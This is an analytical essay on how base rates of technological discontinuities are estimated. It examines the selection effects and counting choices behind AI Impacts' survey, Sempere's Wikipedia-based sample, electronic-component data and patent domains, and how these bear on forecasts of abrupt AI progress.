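# Selection effects and robustness problems in base rates of technological discontinuities

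## How a discontinuity base rate is calculated

Most measures of technology, such as the length of the longest bridge or the strength of the best chess program, improve gradually, so the next figure can be predicted fairly well from those of the past few decades. Occasionally the prediction is badly wrong. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of explosives, which took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power, and then reached about 4,500 times its power with the first nuclear weapons in 1945. Forecasters call such a jump a technological discontinuity, and a few of them have tried to count how often these jumps occur.

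Researchers count past discontinuities to estimate a base rate, which is the frequency of an event in a class of past cases and serves as a starting probability for a new case. An insurer who knows only which town a house is in can start from the share of houses there that burn down in a year, then raise the estimate on learning that the owner stores fireworks in the cellar.

For most of these forecasters, the new case is artificial intelligence. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, explains the reasoning in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the intellectual range of a person). The forecaster first uses history to estimate how likely a jump is in a technology they know nothing in particular about. They then consider arguments that AI is special, for instance that AI systems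 could improve themselves, or that intelligence may turn out to depend on a single simple algorithm. If past technologies rarely jumped, those arguments must be strong to justify expecting a jump in AI. AI Impacts found none of them convincing, though it called the question open, and so stayed near what it described as an "extremely low base rate for all technologies". At that point the group had verified around five discontinuities and had not finished looking.

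Much planning for AI depends on whether its capabilities will jump. If they do, one company or state could gain an advantage that nobody else can contest, and researchers would do better to study warning signs than to extrapolate present trends. If they don't, there is time to test safety measures on each generation of systems before the next one arrives. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes "approximate continuity" and cites the AI Impacts survey as part of the case for it. A low rate of jumps in the survey is only indirect evidence for this assumption, because the survey measures progress against calendar time, while the assumption concerns progress relative to inputs (computing power, research effort and data). The paper expressly allows for a jump in calendar time if AI starts to automate research. The choice of measure also matters for nuclear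 weapons, which look less abrupt against money spent than against time, because the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project.

### Metrics, trends and records

A metric is a measured quantity, such as the span of a bridge in metres or the explosive energy per kilogram of a bomb. "Progress in bridges" is not a metric, because bridges can improve in length, cost or safety, and these need not improve together. A record is the best value anyone had achieved on a metric by a given date, and a trend is the history of a metric's records. A failed prototype or mediocre product does not affect the trend, however novel its design.

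Sources for old records are often vague, so AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out conventions for handling them. If a source gives a value of 10 to 12, the researchers enter 10, the figure they can be confident of. If they know only that an improvement came between 2010 and 2015, they enter it in 2015.

### The size of a jump

A discontinuity is progress that arrives much earlier than the past trend implied, and its size is the number of years by which it is early:

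size in years = (new record − last record) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last record

In AI Impacts' example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and the trend had been gaining two units a year. A new development reaches 800. At the old pace, those 200 units of progress would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

The final subtraction matters for neglected metrics. If nobody improves on a record for a hundred years and someone then makes a century's worth of expected progress at once, the size of the discontinuity is zero.

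Superconductors provide a real case simple enough to check by hand. These materials lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, and the metric is the highest such temperature for any known material. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the main page of the survey, reports that this record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1986 it stood at somewhat over 30 kelvin, and in 1987 a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen passed 90 kelvin. The gain of a little under 60 kelvin equals about 140 years of progress at the old pace, which is the size AI Impacts reports.

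Where a trend grows by a steady percentage each year instead of a steady amount, the same arithmetic applies to its logarithm. Explosives doubled in power twice in a thousand years, or once every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven more doublings, hence some 5,500 years. AI Impacts, working from the detailed data, arrives at roughly 7,000. (On a straight line the same leap would come to about three million years, so a lot hangs on the choice of curve.)

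The only hard part of the formula is the past rate. For each new record, the researchers at AI Impacts looked at the trend up to that point and judged whether it was linear or exponential and where its current stretch began. They then calculated the average rate between the first and last points of that stretch, rather than fitting a line through all the points. They did not score records with fewer than two predecessors, because those records had no trend to depart from. They also excluded the first appearance of anything. For example, the formula would count the first Xootr scooter as infinitely many years of progress, because the number in the world rose from zero to one.

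AI Impacts counts a record as a discontinuity if its size is at least ten years. Discontinuities of ten to a hundred years are moderate, and those of a hundred years or more are large. Chess programs made a jump in 2007 that is clearly visible on a graph, but it does not count because AI Impacts puts its size at a bit over five years.

These thresholds measure a jump relative to the trend's earlier pace, but other researchers define jumps differently. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied catalogues of electronic components and counted an "advance" whenever the best available value rose by more than about 26 percent between one observed year and the next, regardless of the earlier trend. A component that doubled in performance every year would therefore show an advance every year but never a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. Conversely,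 if a metric had been growing by 0.1 percent a year and then rose by 2 percent in a single year, AI Impacts would count a discontinuity of 19 years, while M'Hamdi and Jeong would count no advance. They found that 78 percent of the episodes of advance in their closely studied components lasted a single year. This is good evidence that progress in electronics is lumpy, but it can't be compared directly with a discontinuity rate because the two measure different things.

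If the earlier points are few or scattered, the next one may land a century ahead of the best guess simply because the guess was poor, so the size of a jump does not show whether it should have surprised anyone. AI Impacts therefore had a researcher judge whether each discontinuity clearly departed from a well-formed trend, and called those that did "robust". The Pyramid of Djoser was judged robust. The Meidum Pyramid, the next record in height, is also a large discontinuity by the formula, but Grace judged it not robust because it is hard to say what the trend was after one such leap. Argon flashes, a very bright artificial light source from 1943, were a discontinuity of about a thousand years but were also judged not robust. There is no formula for this step, and the judgements in the published list are Grace's own. She wrote that she would not be surprised if further checking changed the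 list of large robust events by an item or two, but would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

This method can miss a sudden change of pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines log-perplexity, a measure of how badly OpenAI's models predict unseen text. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since been falling by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Under the formula, a full year at the new pace counts as a jump of about six years, because it brings seven years of progress at the old pace and one year has passed. A single step would reach the ten-year threshold only if it came about twenty months after the previous record, and OpenAI's series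 has a new model every few months on average. AI Impacts' researchers also start a new, faster trend after two fast points in a row, so a sevenfold acceleration could occur without a single discontinuity being recorded. In the historical data, though, the two tended to occur together. Grace saw a sharp change of pace in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

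### What the AI Impacts survey found

AI Impacts began its survey in 2015, made its methods more consistent in 2019 and published the summary in April 2020. The survey covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. The table gives the counts from AI Impacts and Grace.

| | All | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
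| Events behind them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32 percent) had at least one large robust discontinuity. This is the figure that people quote, and it is in the bottom right corner.

The ten events behind the 14 large robust discontinuities are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first transatlantic telegraph cable (1858), the second (1866), the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun (a German cannon of the First World War that fired shells 25 miles up), the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and the superconductor of 1987.

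Events and discontinuities differ in number because one event can break several trends. The 1919 flight set a record for carrying passengers across the Atlantic and another for carrying bombs. Grace points out that anyone can define as many similar trends as they like, so the absolute number of discontinuities means little. She prefers to count events, and to use discontinuities only as a proportion of the trends examined.

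The proportion also has this problem. Grace's descriptions make it possible to identify the 12 trends involved, and five of them come from just two objects. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three, all versions of "tallest structure" that coincide until much later in history. The *Great Eastern* accounts for the other two, its cargo capacity and its weight. Counting by area, nine of the 21, or 43 percent, had a large robust discontinuity. Both counts describe the same history, which gives no reason to prefer 43 percent to 32.

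The survey found no discontinuity in many trends, including the energy of particle accelerators and the capacity of communication lines. Penicillin caused none in deaths from syphilis. The survey also found none in its two AI trends, the strength of chess programs and the error rate in ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs. The celebrated AlexNet program of 2012 was only a few years ahead of the ImageNet trend, which was just two years old. As Grace says, two trends are too few to show that AI progress is smoother than progress in other technologies.

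She concluded overall that discontinuities are more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". That implies a noticeably higher rate than "extremely low", so anyone who cites AI Impacts for a low rate should say which statement they mean.

The 32 percent comes from a survey that started with suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. AI Impacts says the survey does not attempt to estimate how often arbitrary trends jump, and offers at most "a loose upper bound". Sempere likewise argues in *A prior for technological discontinuities* that a search for jumps cannot show how common they are. Even the upper bound is uncertain, because the researchers followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps in the rest. The bound is also on the chance that a trend has a large robust discontinuity somewhere in the period its data cover, not on the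 chance of a jump in the next decade. That period is thousands of years for structure heights and two years for ImageNet.

DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes how extensively AI Impacts looked for discontinuities, and reasons that if a search biased towards finding large jumps turns up only a few, the true rate must be low. This argument is fair but limited. A ceiling of 32 percent is compatible with a rate of 25 percent or 1 percent, and the survey alone is not enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

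### The choices behind the percentage

To get any such percentage from history, a researcher has to make at least six choices, and the *Great Eastern*, a ship that weighed about five times as much as any before it, involves all of them. The first is whether to include ship size among the trends. The second is the metric, since tonnage shows a leap but profit would not, because the ship ran at a loss for years. The third is the curve fitted to past progress. The jump is worth around 400 years of earlier progress on the survey's usual assumptions, but only 11 or 13 years on a steeper curve that fits the earlier ships better. The fourth is which records to use. AI Impacts had no full list of the world's largest ships, so it used the British navy's biggest warships as a stand-in. The fifth is the lineage, the series of earlier technologies with which a new one is compared. A passenger steamer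 might belong with other steamers, with warships or with all vessels. The sixth is the unit of exposure, or what the jumps are counted against. One large ship in two centuries of shipbuilding can be counted per trend, per year, per new record or per unit of total growth in size, and each gives a different rate.

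## Which trends belong in the count

Whether ship size belongs in the count depends on which trends the count should represent. "All technology trends" isn't a definite set, because a researcher can always split a metric into narrower ones or combine it with another to make a third. So nobody could write a complete list of trends to sample from, as a pollster samples from an electoral roll.

Cotton ginning, the removal of seeds from cotton fibre, shows how many metrics a single technology can have. AI Impacts lists eight that a better gin might improve, including the amount a machine can gin per minute in a laboratory, the amount its users gin per day, the amount per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, the number of injuries and the number of gins in use. Even these are not fully specific, because someone still has to decide whose figures to accept. The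 researchers collected productivity figures for only one metric, pounds ginned per person per day. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* explains that the cost of a dollar's worth of cotton would have been closer to what people were trying to improve, but output per person was simpler and sources often reported it.

Grace writes that "arbitrarily many similar trends can be defined", so a researcher can change the percentage without learning anything new about history. For example, explosive energy per gram jumped in 1945, and the same measure divided by the number of people needed to set off the bomb presumably jumped too. Adding twenty variants like this would raise the share of trends with a large robust discontinuity from 12 in 38 to 32 in 58, or 55 percent. Adding twenty variants of particle accelerator energy, which rose smoothly, would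 lower it to 12 in 58, or 21 percent.

AI Impacts excluded metrics that someone had constructed to contain a jump, such as seltzer deliveries to Grace's street around the time her household found the cheapest shop. It also excluded metrics far from anyone's concern, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and close variants of metrics it already knew to jump. People care about the remaining metrics, but much more about some than others. The survey includes ship tonnage but not profit, even though a shipowner presumably wants tonnage mainly as a means to profit.

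### How AI Impacts chose its trends

The survey grew out of an appeal for examples. In 2015 AI Impacts knew of two good ones, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and offered roughly $50 to $500 for each further case. Hsu (2015) passed the offer on to *Discover* readers in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. The group would pay more for bigger and sharper jumps and for broader metrics, and less as examples accumulated. It guessed that another case as good as nuclear weapons would earn about $500. It offered nothing for reports of technologies that had improved smoothly. Entrants had to explain what had caused the abrupt progress, name the metric, and cite sources.

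The researchers also posted questions on Facebook and Quora, asked people they knew, searched Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes, and found more candidates while investigating earlier ones. AI Impacts reports around ninety suggestions in total, some of them technologies and others trends. When the group wrote up its methods, it had not started or not finished investigating about fifty of them.

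How much those fifty matter depends on why the team left them. In AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), a podcast interview, Grace recalled that some had arrived when the team already had more than it could handle, and that for others the data were hard to find. She warned that she might not remember well, since some of the work dated from 2015. Late arrival probably has little to do with whether a technology jumped, though people may send in the most famous cases first. Missing data is a bigger concern, because technologies with poor records may differ from the rest.

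The interviewer asked what share of the leftover suggestions would turn out to be discontinuous. Grace guessed roughly the survey's own rate, which she gave as ten very big jumps in 38 trends. Ten is the number of events, and the corresponding number of trends is twelve, but the difference hardly matters for a guess this rough. She was less sure which way the guess might be wrong. She first thought a big jump was easier to establish than the absence of one, but then doubted this because a researcher needs enough earlier data to show that nothing almost as good already existed.

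After taking up a suggestion, the team chose metrics to investigate. AI Impacts gives the invented example of a tip that fishing hooks became radically stronger in 1997. The researchers would look for data on the strength of hooks, their cost, and how many fish a single hook could catch. They favoured metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could easily find clear data, and they often set a metric aside after starting on it. The suspicion of a jump therefore affected the sample through both the choice of area and the choice of metric.

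The group wanted to learn "roughly how easy it is to find large discontinuities" and where they tend to arise, and it acknowledges that its cases are probably "heavily skewed" towards jumps. To avoid this skew, a researcher would need a sampling frame, an explicit list from which to draw cases without regard to whether they contain jumps.

Anyone who reuses these cases takes on the same bias. A commenter on *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the post drew heavily on the survey for its historical technologies, when other important technologies had developed without jumps.

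### Whether 32 percent is an upper bound

AI Impacts' loose upper bound is a sensible inference from a search for jumps, but it depends on the assumptions that the researchers were good at picking jumpy trends, found the jumps in those trends, and followed each trend for long enough.

AI Impacts sorted its 38 trends by type and classed 16 as "product features", meaning qualities of usable things, such as the size of a ship, that are far from being the things' whole purpose. Eleven of these 16 had a large discontinuity (robust or not), against four of the other 22. Grace takes the abundance of product features as some evidence that the team had steered towards trends more likely to have discontinuities. She adds that product features may also be easier to measure, so that researchers are more inclined to look at them and more able to find discontinuities in them. On either explanation, the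 mix of trends affects the result. If product features had made up a quarter of the sample, and the rate of large discontinuities in each group had stayed the same, the share of all trends with a large discontinuity would have been 31 percent instead of 39.

Grace also gives a reason to think the picking worked badly. Early in the project she believed discontinuities were very rare, because the team received few promising suggestions and suggested cases often turned out not to be discontinuous. Later the team received better suggestions and "found many discontinuities where we weren't necessarily looking for them". She concluded that she had read too much into the difficulty of finding good cases, and that a few existed that the team had not been very effective at seeking out.

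The height of structures is a good example. AI Impacts mentions the Burj Khalifa, the Dubai skyscraper that holds the current record, as the sort of discontinuity a person might suggest. *Historic trends in structure heights* rates it as a moderate discontinuity, worth between 32 and 90 years of progress depending on the trend. The large, robust discontinuity in the same data was the Pyramid of Djoser, which is more than 4,600 years older. Cotton is a similar case. Eli Whitney's famous gin of 1793 came out at 10 to 25 years of progress, while two obscure machines from 1747 and 1788 came out at over a thousand years each, although AI Impacts thinks gaps in the early figures could easily account for both.

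If the team was poor at telling which trends would jump, its sample is less skewed than the bounty and the image searches suggest, and the true rate is closer to 32 percent. Grace's admission weakens the case for a very low rate, but only partly, because some of the unexpected finds were not robust. She says the later, more systematic methods found many cases that don't look remarkable to the naked eye and whose importance is unclear.

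The assumption that the researchers found the jumps in their trends is weaker. Grace reports that for seven of the 38 there was usually too little data to draw a trend, so the team mostly looked for evidence on whether one particular development was plausibly a jump. It found no discontinuities in these seven, and all of them count as trends without a jump. Excluding them raises the share of trends with a jump to 12 in 31, or 39 percent. The team also found no discontinuities in the three metrics closest to overall value, which account for both cost and performance, but Grace notes that these were especially hard to measure, so the team was more likely to miss some. The robustness test also lowers the count, since it excludes real jumps that follow a patchy record.

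The survey misses jumps in metrics that have no usable data. These metrics might be jumpier than the rest, though it is hard to say. Large, competitive industries tend to keep good figures, and constant effort to improve a product may also make its progress smoother. Grace lists the effect of effort as a question for future work. If effort does smooth progress, the need for data biases the sample towards smooth trends, which partly offsets the bias from searching for jumps.

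Short periods of study also lower the figure, because a metric that was smooth over a few decades may have jumped earlier. The researchers followed chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and deaths from syphilis from 1916 to 2015. For military payloads crossing the Atlantic, they examined 1492 to 1493 and 1841 to 1957. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* explains that the data for the centuries in between were too incomplete to show how continuous progress was.

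If half of all comparable trends contained a large robust discontinuity, an unskewed sample of 38 would be expected to include 19, seven more than the survey found. The seven trends with little data could account for the difference only if all of them contained undetected jumps. If the researchers had any success at picking trends with jumps, they would have to have missed even more. A true rate of 40 percent would require only about three missed jumps in an unskewed sample, and luck alone could explain a gap of that size. So 32 percent is a rough upper bound, which the true rate could exceed somewhat but probably not by much. How far below 32 percent the true rate might be depends mainly on the selection ratio (how many times more likely a trend with a jump was to enter the sample than one without), which nobody has measured.

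### Trends that share a jump

Four of the ten events behind the large robust discontinuities came from three trends, the speeds at which passengers, military payloads and short messages could cross the Atlantic. The events were the two telegraph cables, the non-stop flight of 1919 and the first intercontinental missile.

Two of the three trends, payload and passenger travel, are nearly the same. The payload trend covers any vehicle that could have carried a weapon across the Atlantic, whether or not it ever did, so until 1957 its records were the passenger records. AI Impacts counts six discontinuities in the payload trend, five of which also appear in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel*. The message trend is more distinct, because from 1858 a message could travel without a vehicle. Even so, the first discontinuity in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic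 message speed* is Columbus's second voyage in 1493, which is also a discontinuity in the other two trends. The voyage isn't among the ten events because Grace did not judge it robust.

In each of the four events, a fast technology was shut out until its range was long enough to cross the ocean. Grace suggests that aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but could not compete for the Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. By then they were roughly four times as fast as the best liners. Missiles overtook aeroplanes in much the same way, and people had used the telegraph on land before anyone laid a cable across the ocean. The four events are therefore good evidence that ocean crossings produce jumps, but they are not four independent pieces of evidence about technology in general. If someone had also suggested Pacific crossings, the survey would probably have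 found several more jumps.

The overlap is even greater for tall structures. AI Impacts followed four height trends and found 25 discontinuities, more than a quarter of the survey's 88. They include 15 of the survey's 39 large discontinuities. Most of these are the same few buildings appearing two or three times. The trends do differ, though. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest one standing at the time, so a researcher who wanted to keep only one trend would have to decide which.

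Smooth trends also have near-duplicates. AI Impacts tracked three measures of particle accelerators and three of telecommunications, and found no discontinuity in any of them. The group's rule against close variants applied to metrics it already knew to jump, so it didn't exclude smooth ones. Merging only the trends that share a jump makes the percentage of trends with discontinuities too low, while counting every variant separately gives extra weight to the subjects with the most measures.

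Counting by area introduces its own bias. An area counts as discontinuous if any of its metrics jumped, so areas with more metrics have more chances to qualify. Explosives count because nuclear weapons brought a jump in energy per unit of weight, although the cost-effectiveness of explosives did not clearly improve. A fairer method would count the fraction of each area's metrics that jumped, so explosives would contribute one half and structure heights three quarters. The result would still depend on how areas are defined. AI Impacts, for example, treats the three Atlantic trends as three areas and the four height trends as one.

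The table shows how the share of cases with a large robust discontinuity changes under several of these choices.

| What to count | Cases with a jump | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trends, as in the survey | 12 of 38 | 32% |
| Trends, without the seven that had little data | 12 of 31 | 39% |
| Trends, treating Djoser's three as one and the *Great Eastern*'s two as one | 9 of 35 | 26% |
| Areas, as in the survey | 9 of 21 | 43% |
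| Areas, treating the three Atlantic ones as one | 7 of 19 | 37% |

Counting events, as Grace prefers, avoids the problem of duplicates. But the number of events grows as people search new areas, and it has no natural denominator, because nobody can list all the inventions that might have broken a trend but did not. Dividing events by trends, as in "ten in 38", can also give nonsensical rates, since a single trend can contain several events. For Atlantic message speed alone, the rate would be 200 percent, because two cables count as events in one trend.

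For someone forecasting a single metric, the share of trends is the most natural of these figures, as long as closely related trends aren't counted several times. The spread from 26 to 43 percent is fairly small compared with the uncertainty about selection. Overlap also means that the 38 trends provide less evidence than 38 unrelated ones would. The usual 95 percent margin of error on a share like this would be about 15 points either way for 38 unrelated trends drawn at random, and more than 20 for 19 areas.

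### Narrow and broad metrics

The percentage also depends on how broad the metrics are. AI Impacts expects miles per dollar to be jumpier for Xootr scooters than for scooters generally, and jumpier for scooters than for all transport. Grace has the same intuition about the top speeds of Volkswagens, cars and transport as a whole.

Broad trends can miss jumps that show up in narrow ones, partly because a broad record is the best of many narrow records. If the fastest Volkswagen goes from 100 to 150 miles an hour in a year when another company already sells a car that does 200, the Volkswagen record jumps but the record for all cars stays the same. Similarly, if one plantation doubles its cotton output, the national total barely changes.

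A narrow metric can also jump when people put an existing ability to a new use. Grace's example in AXRP is an imaginary chess-like game called "shmess". If programmers worked on chess for decades and then one of them wrote a shmess program, the level of computer play at shmess would go from nothing to very good at once. Someone tracking programs for chess-like games in general would see nothing unusual.

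This suggests that a sample of mostly narrow metrics would give a higher rate than a sample of broad ones. The bounty offered more for broad metrics, which may have slightly reduced the survey's bias towards jumps.

But a broad metric can be less smooth than a narrow one, because, as Grace points out, a narrow trend can rise steadily from below and overtake the broader record. Suppose rockets climb higher every year while balloons and guns start ahead but improve more slowly. The altitude record will start rising much faster when rockets take the lead, even though rockets have improved steadily throughout. In 1957, pellets shot into space set an altitude record that AI Impacts counts as a 35-year discontinuity. Grace notes that the pellets would have been less surprising to someone who had extrapolated from liquid-fuel rockets alone.

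The trend in Atlantic crossing speed is broad enough to include any vehicle, so aeroplanes could take the record from ships, but narrow enough to exclude them until they could cross that ocean, by which time they were much faster than ships. Without the requirement to cross the ocean, the jump might well have disappeared. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the record liner of 1909. Grace calculates that if the aeroplane had been able to cross the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships, too little to count as a discontinuity.

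## Samples drawn without looking for jumps

A researcher can avoid the bias of searching for jumps by taking a list that someone else compiled for another purpose and examining all of it or a random sample. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) shows how much this can matter. In 2010 a council advising the US president wrote that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Its only evidence was linear solvers, which handle one class of mathematical problem. Sherry and Thompson instead examined 113 types of problem from computer science textbooks. For problems with a million items of input, algorithms had improved faster than hardware in only 30 percent of the types, so the council's example, though real, was unrepresentative.

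Drawing cases from an existing list keeps those without jumps in the denominator and prevents the researcher from dropping dull cases or adding striking ones. But the people who compiled the list may have included some technologies because they succeeded suddenly, and the researcher still has to choose a metric for each item and decide what counts as a jump. The list also affects whether the base rate is the share of technologies that ever jumped or the share of years with a jump, which are different quantities even if both come from the same history.

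### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He read briefly about each, mostly in its Wikipedia entry, and judged whether its progress had included a discontinuity. He thought 19 had one, 13 might have, and 18 probably did not. He rated 12 of the 50 (24 percent) as having a "big" discontinuity.

Sempere relied on judgement because he wanted a rate for all discontinuities, including those that nobody can quantify. He thought AI Impacts' robustness test excluded real jumps just because the data were poor or ambiguous. For example, he found it hard to believe that the survey's large robust discontinuities did not include the fall in book prices after printing reached Europe. He accepted that his method was less rigorous, and that someone with an interest in discontinuities might see too many. He suggested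 that several people could rate the same list to reduce this bias, but the published ratings are his alone.

Sempere also used a looser notion of a jump than AI Impacts did. He counted aviation because the Wright brothers' progress was rapid and anomalous. He counted radar because state funding advanced it so quickly, although it improved gradually over several versions during the Second World War. Both cases fall near the start of a technology, where AI Impacts would have found little or no trend to depart from. For transistors, he pointed to the MOSFET, a type that was much easier to miniaturise than its predecessor. As he noted, the MOSFET was worse than its predecessor in its first years, so it set no record when it arrived.

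A commenter objected that anyone who digs through enough archives with enough hindsight can find some measure on which a development was continuous. Sempere answered that he had not done such digging, and that 24 percent would be too low if he had wrongly moved some big discontinuities into the smaller categories. This is a fair reply, but he had also admitted a bias toward seeing too many discontinuities, which would make 24 percent too high.

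To get a figure comparable with AI Impacts', Sempere assumed that a thorough investigation would confirm about a third of his 12 as large and robust. This leaves 4 in 50, or 8 percent, which he rounded to about 10. He gave 8 to 24 percent as a plausible range.

The reduction assumes that none of the other 38 technologies had a large robust discontinuity. This is doubtful, since AI Impacts found many jumps where it was not looking for them. If one in twenty of the 38 had a jump that Sempere missed, the total would rise from four to about six, or 12 percent of the sample.

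A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the two studies measure different stages of a selection process. Only some technologies look like strong candidates for a discontinuity after a quick inspection, and only some of those prove to have a large, robust one when someone collects the data. Sempere's 24 percent is roughly the share of all technologies that pass the first stage, and the survey's 32 percent is the share of strong candidates that pass the second. On this account, it is correct to multiply the two percentages, as Sempere in effect did.

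The researcher could also check some of the ratings, because AI Impacts had investigated eight of the 50 technologies. Sempere had rated seven of these as plausibly having a big discontinuity and the eighth as possibly having a medium one. AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three of the eight, all large and robust. Excluding the eighth, three of the seven ratings held up, or 43 percent, compared with the one-third Sempere had assumed. At that rate, about five of his 12 would hold up.

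Even so, the researcher suspected that Sempere's estimate was too high, because some of his categories, such as robotics, were so broad that most of them might contain a jump even if jumps were very rare. The researcher thought that AI might be best compared with these broad fields, and if so, a rate of about 42 percent (the researcher's rounding of three in seven) could be right. However, that rate comes from cases that already looked promising. The researcher also doubted that a rate for all of AI would be much use for AI safety, since a jump in diagnosing cancer would be far less worrying than one in predicting geopolitics.

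Sempere replied that eight cases are very few. If the true rate were 32 percent, a sample of eight would contain two discontinuities 28 percent of the time and three 27 percent of the time, so he took finding three as a sign that his estimate was roughly right. This is weak evidence, because the 95 percent confidence interval for three in eight runs from about 9 to 76 percent.

He sorted his list into broad and less broad technologies and found big discontinuities in 24 percent of each group, which corresponds to 5 of 21 broad technologies and 7 of 29 narrower ones. Medium discontinuities were more common in the broad group, at 29 percent against 10, which he thought was somewhat consistent with the researcher's suggestion. He suggested that breadth might not matter much overall because a broad field has more places where a jump can occur, but each jump moves the field as a whole by less.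 With groups this small, though, the observed rates of big discontinuities could be similar even if the true rates differed a lot.

The list itself may also favour jumps, because an abrupt improvement is one of the things that makes a technology worth including in a history. Sempere reasoned that Wikipedia's editors were probably not thinking about discontinuities, although they may have favoured technologies that came easily to mind or were prominent in the English-speaking world. Even so, if the editors were twice as likely to list a technology that had made a big jump as one that had not, a rate of 24 percent in the list would correspond to only 14 percent among all technologies. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, make the related complaint that lists of inventions tend to overrate single inventions when much progress comes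 from a series of them.

### Electronic components

M'Hamdi and Jeong collected 1.74 million records of electronic components from the catalogues of two distributors, DigiKey and Mouser. Each of their measures is one specification of one kind of component, such as the clock speed of a memory chip. For each year, they found the value that only the best 1 percent of products surpassed, and they treated the highest such value up to that year as the frontier. A single exceptional product or a typing error in a catalogue is therefore unlikely to create a jump.

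The researchers started with 907 candidate measures. Of these, 661 had enough data, 722 had changed enough, and 556 passed both tests. A review of what each measure meant reduced the number to 206. The researchers then withheld two that mixed incompatible quantities (one combined a transistor's leakage current with the current it could carry), leaving 204.

To count as having "changed enough", a measure had to have moved by at least 0.15 on a base-ten logarithmic scale, or about 41 percent. The 185 candidates that failed this test had moved too little to contain a sizeable jump. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of how components improve, but a base rate needs them in the denominator. The full list of 907 is a fair sampling frame, but the sample of 204 was chosen partly by outcome, since a measure could pass the test because it had jumped.

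M'Hamdi and Jeong used a threshold of 26 percent (0.10 log units) and counted 270 advances in 2,449 yearly observations across the 204 measures, or 11 percent. Leaving out the static measures probably had little effect. Of the 661 candidates with enough data, 105 were excluded because they had changed too little. If these had as many years of data as the others and no advances, adding them back would lower the rate from 11 percent to about 9. The cut from 556 measures to 206 could matter more, because it removed far more measures and depended on judgement.

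The study's main results come from a separate set of 29 hand-picked measures. These had 63 episodes of advance, meaning unbroken runs of years with an advance in each. Forty-nine of the episodes, the 78 percent mentioned earlier, lasted a single observed year. The share stayed between 72 and 83 percent when the threshold was varied from 0.05 to 0.30 log units. In 73 three-year windows that began with an advance, the first gain supplied on average 79.3 percent of the total improvement, measured in logarithms, compared with the third it would have supplied under steady growth.

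Both percentages describe what happens once an advance has occurred, so neither is a rate of jumps. Similarly, you can't work out how often a place has thunderstorms from the fact that most of them are short.

Chance alone could also produce much of this pattern. If advances occurred at random in 11 percent of years, 89 percent of episodes would last one year, because the next year would usually have no advance. The 29 hand-picked measures may have advanced more often than the rest, and a rate of 22 percent would produce the observed 78 percent. The 79.3 percent figure has a similar weakness, because a window chosen for its unusually good first year is likely to continue with more ordinary ones.

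M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that they would need to compare their results with models of smooth progress and of rare random events before establishing a real pattern of pauses and bursts. They did test the timing of advances in the larger sample and found no clear departure from random timing after allowing for slow changes in how common advances were. Their data are good evidence against steady growth, but the advances may just be occasional good years.

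These advances are also much smaller than the jumps that interest forecasters. On a measure that had been growing by 5 percent a year, a 26 percent gain is worth a little under five years of progress. Such a gain would reach the ten-year threshold only on a measure that had been growing by about 2 percent a year or less. With 5 percent growth, a hundred-year discontinuity would require the measure to rise about 140-fold in a single year, which is more than twenty times the 26 percent threshold on a logarithmic scale. Only 18 episodes in the 29 measures met the strictest threshold tested, a 2.5-fold rise (0.40 log units), which would be a discontinuity of about 18 years at 5 percent growth.

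### Patent domains

The nearest thing to a list of all technologies comes from Singh, Triulzi and Magee, who divided the US patent system into 1,757 domains. A domain is a body of inventions that do the same job using the same kind of knowledge. Until 2015 the US patent office used two classification systems, so the researchers looked for overlaps between classes in the two systems and kept every overlap that contained enough patents. These domains cover 97 percent of US patents, and the researchers did not choose them based on how their performance had improved.

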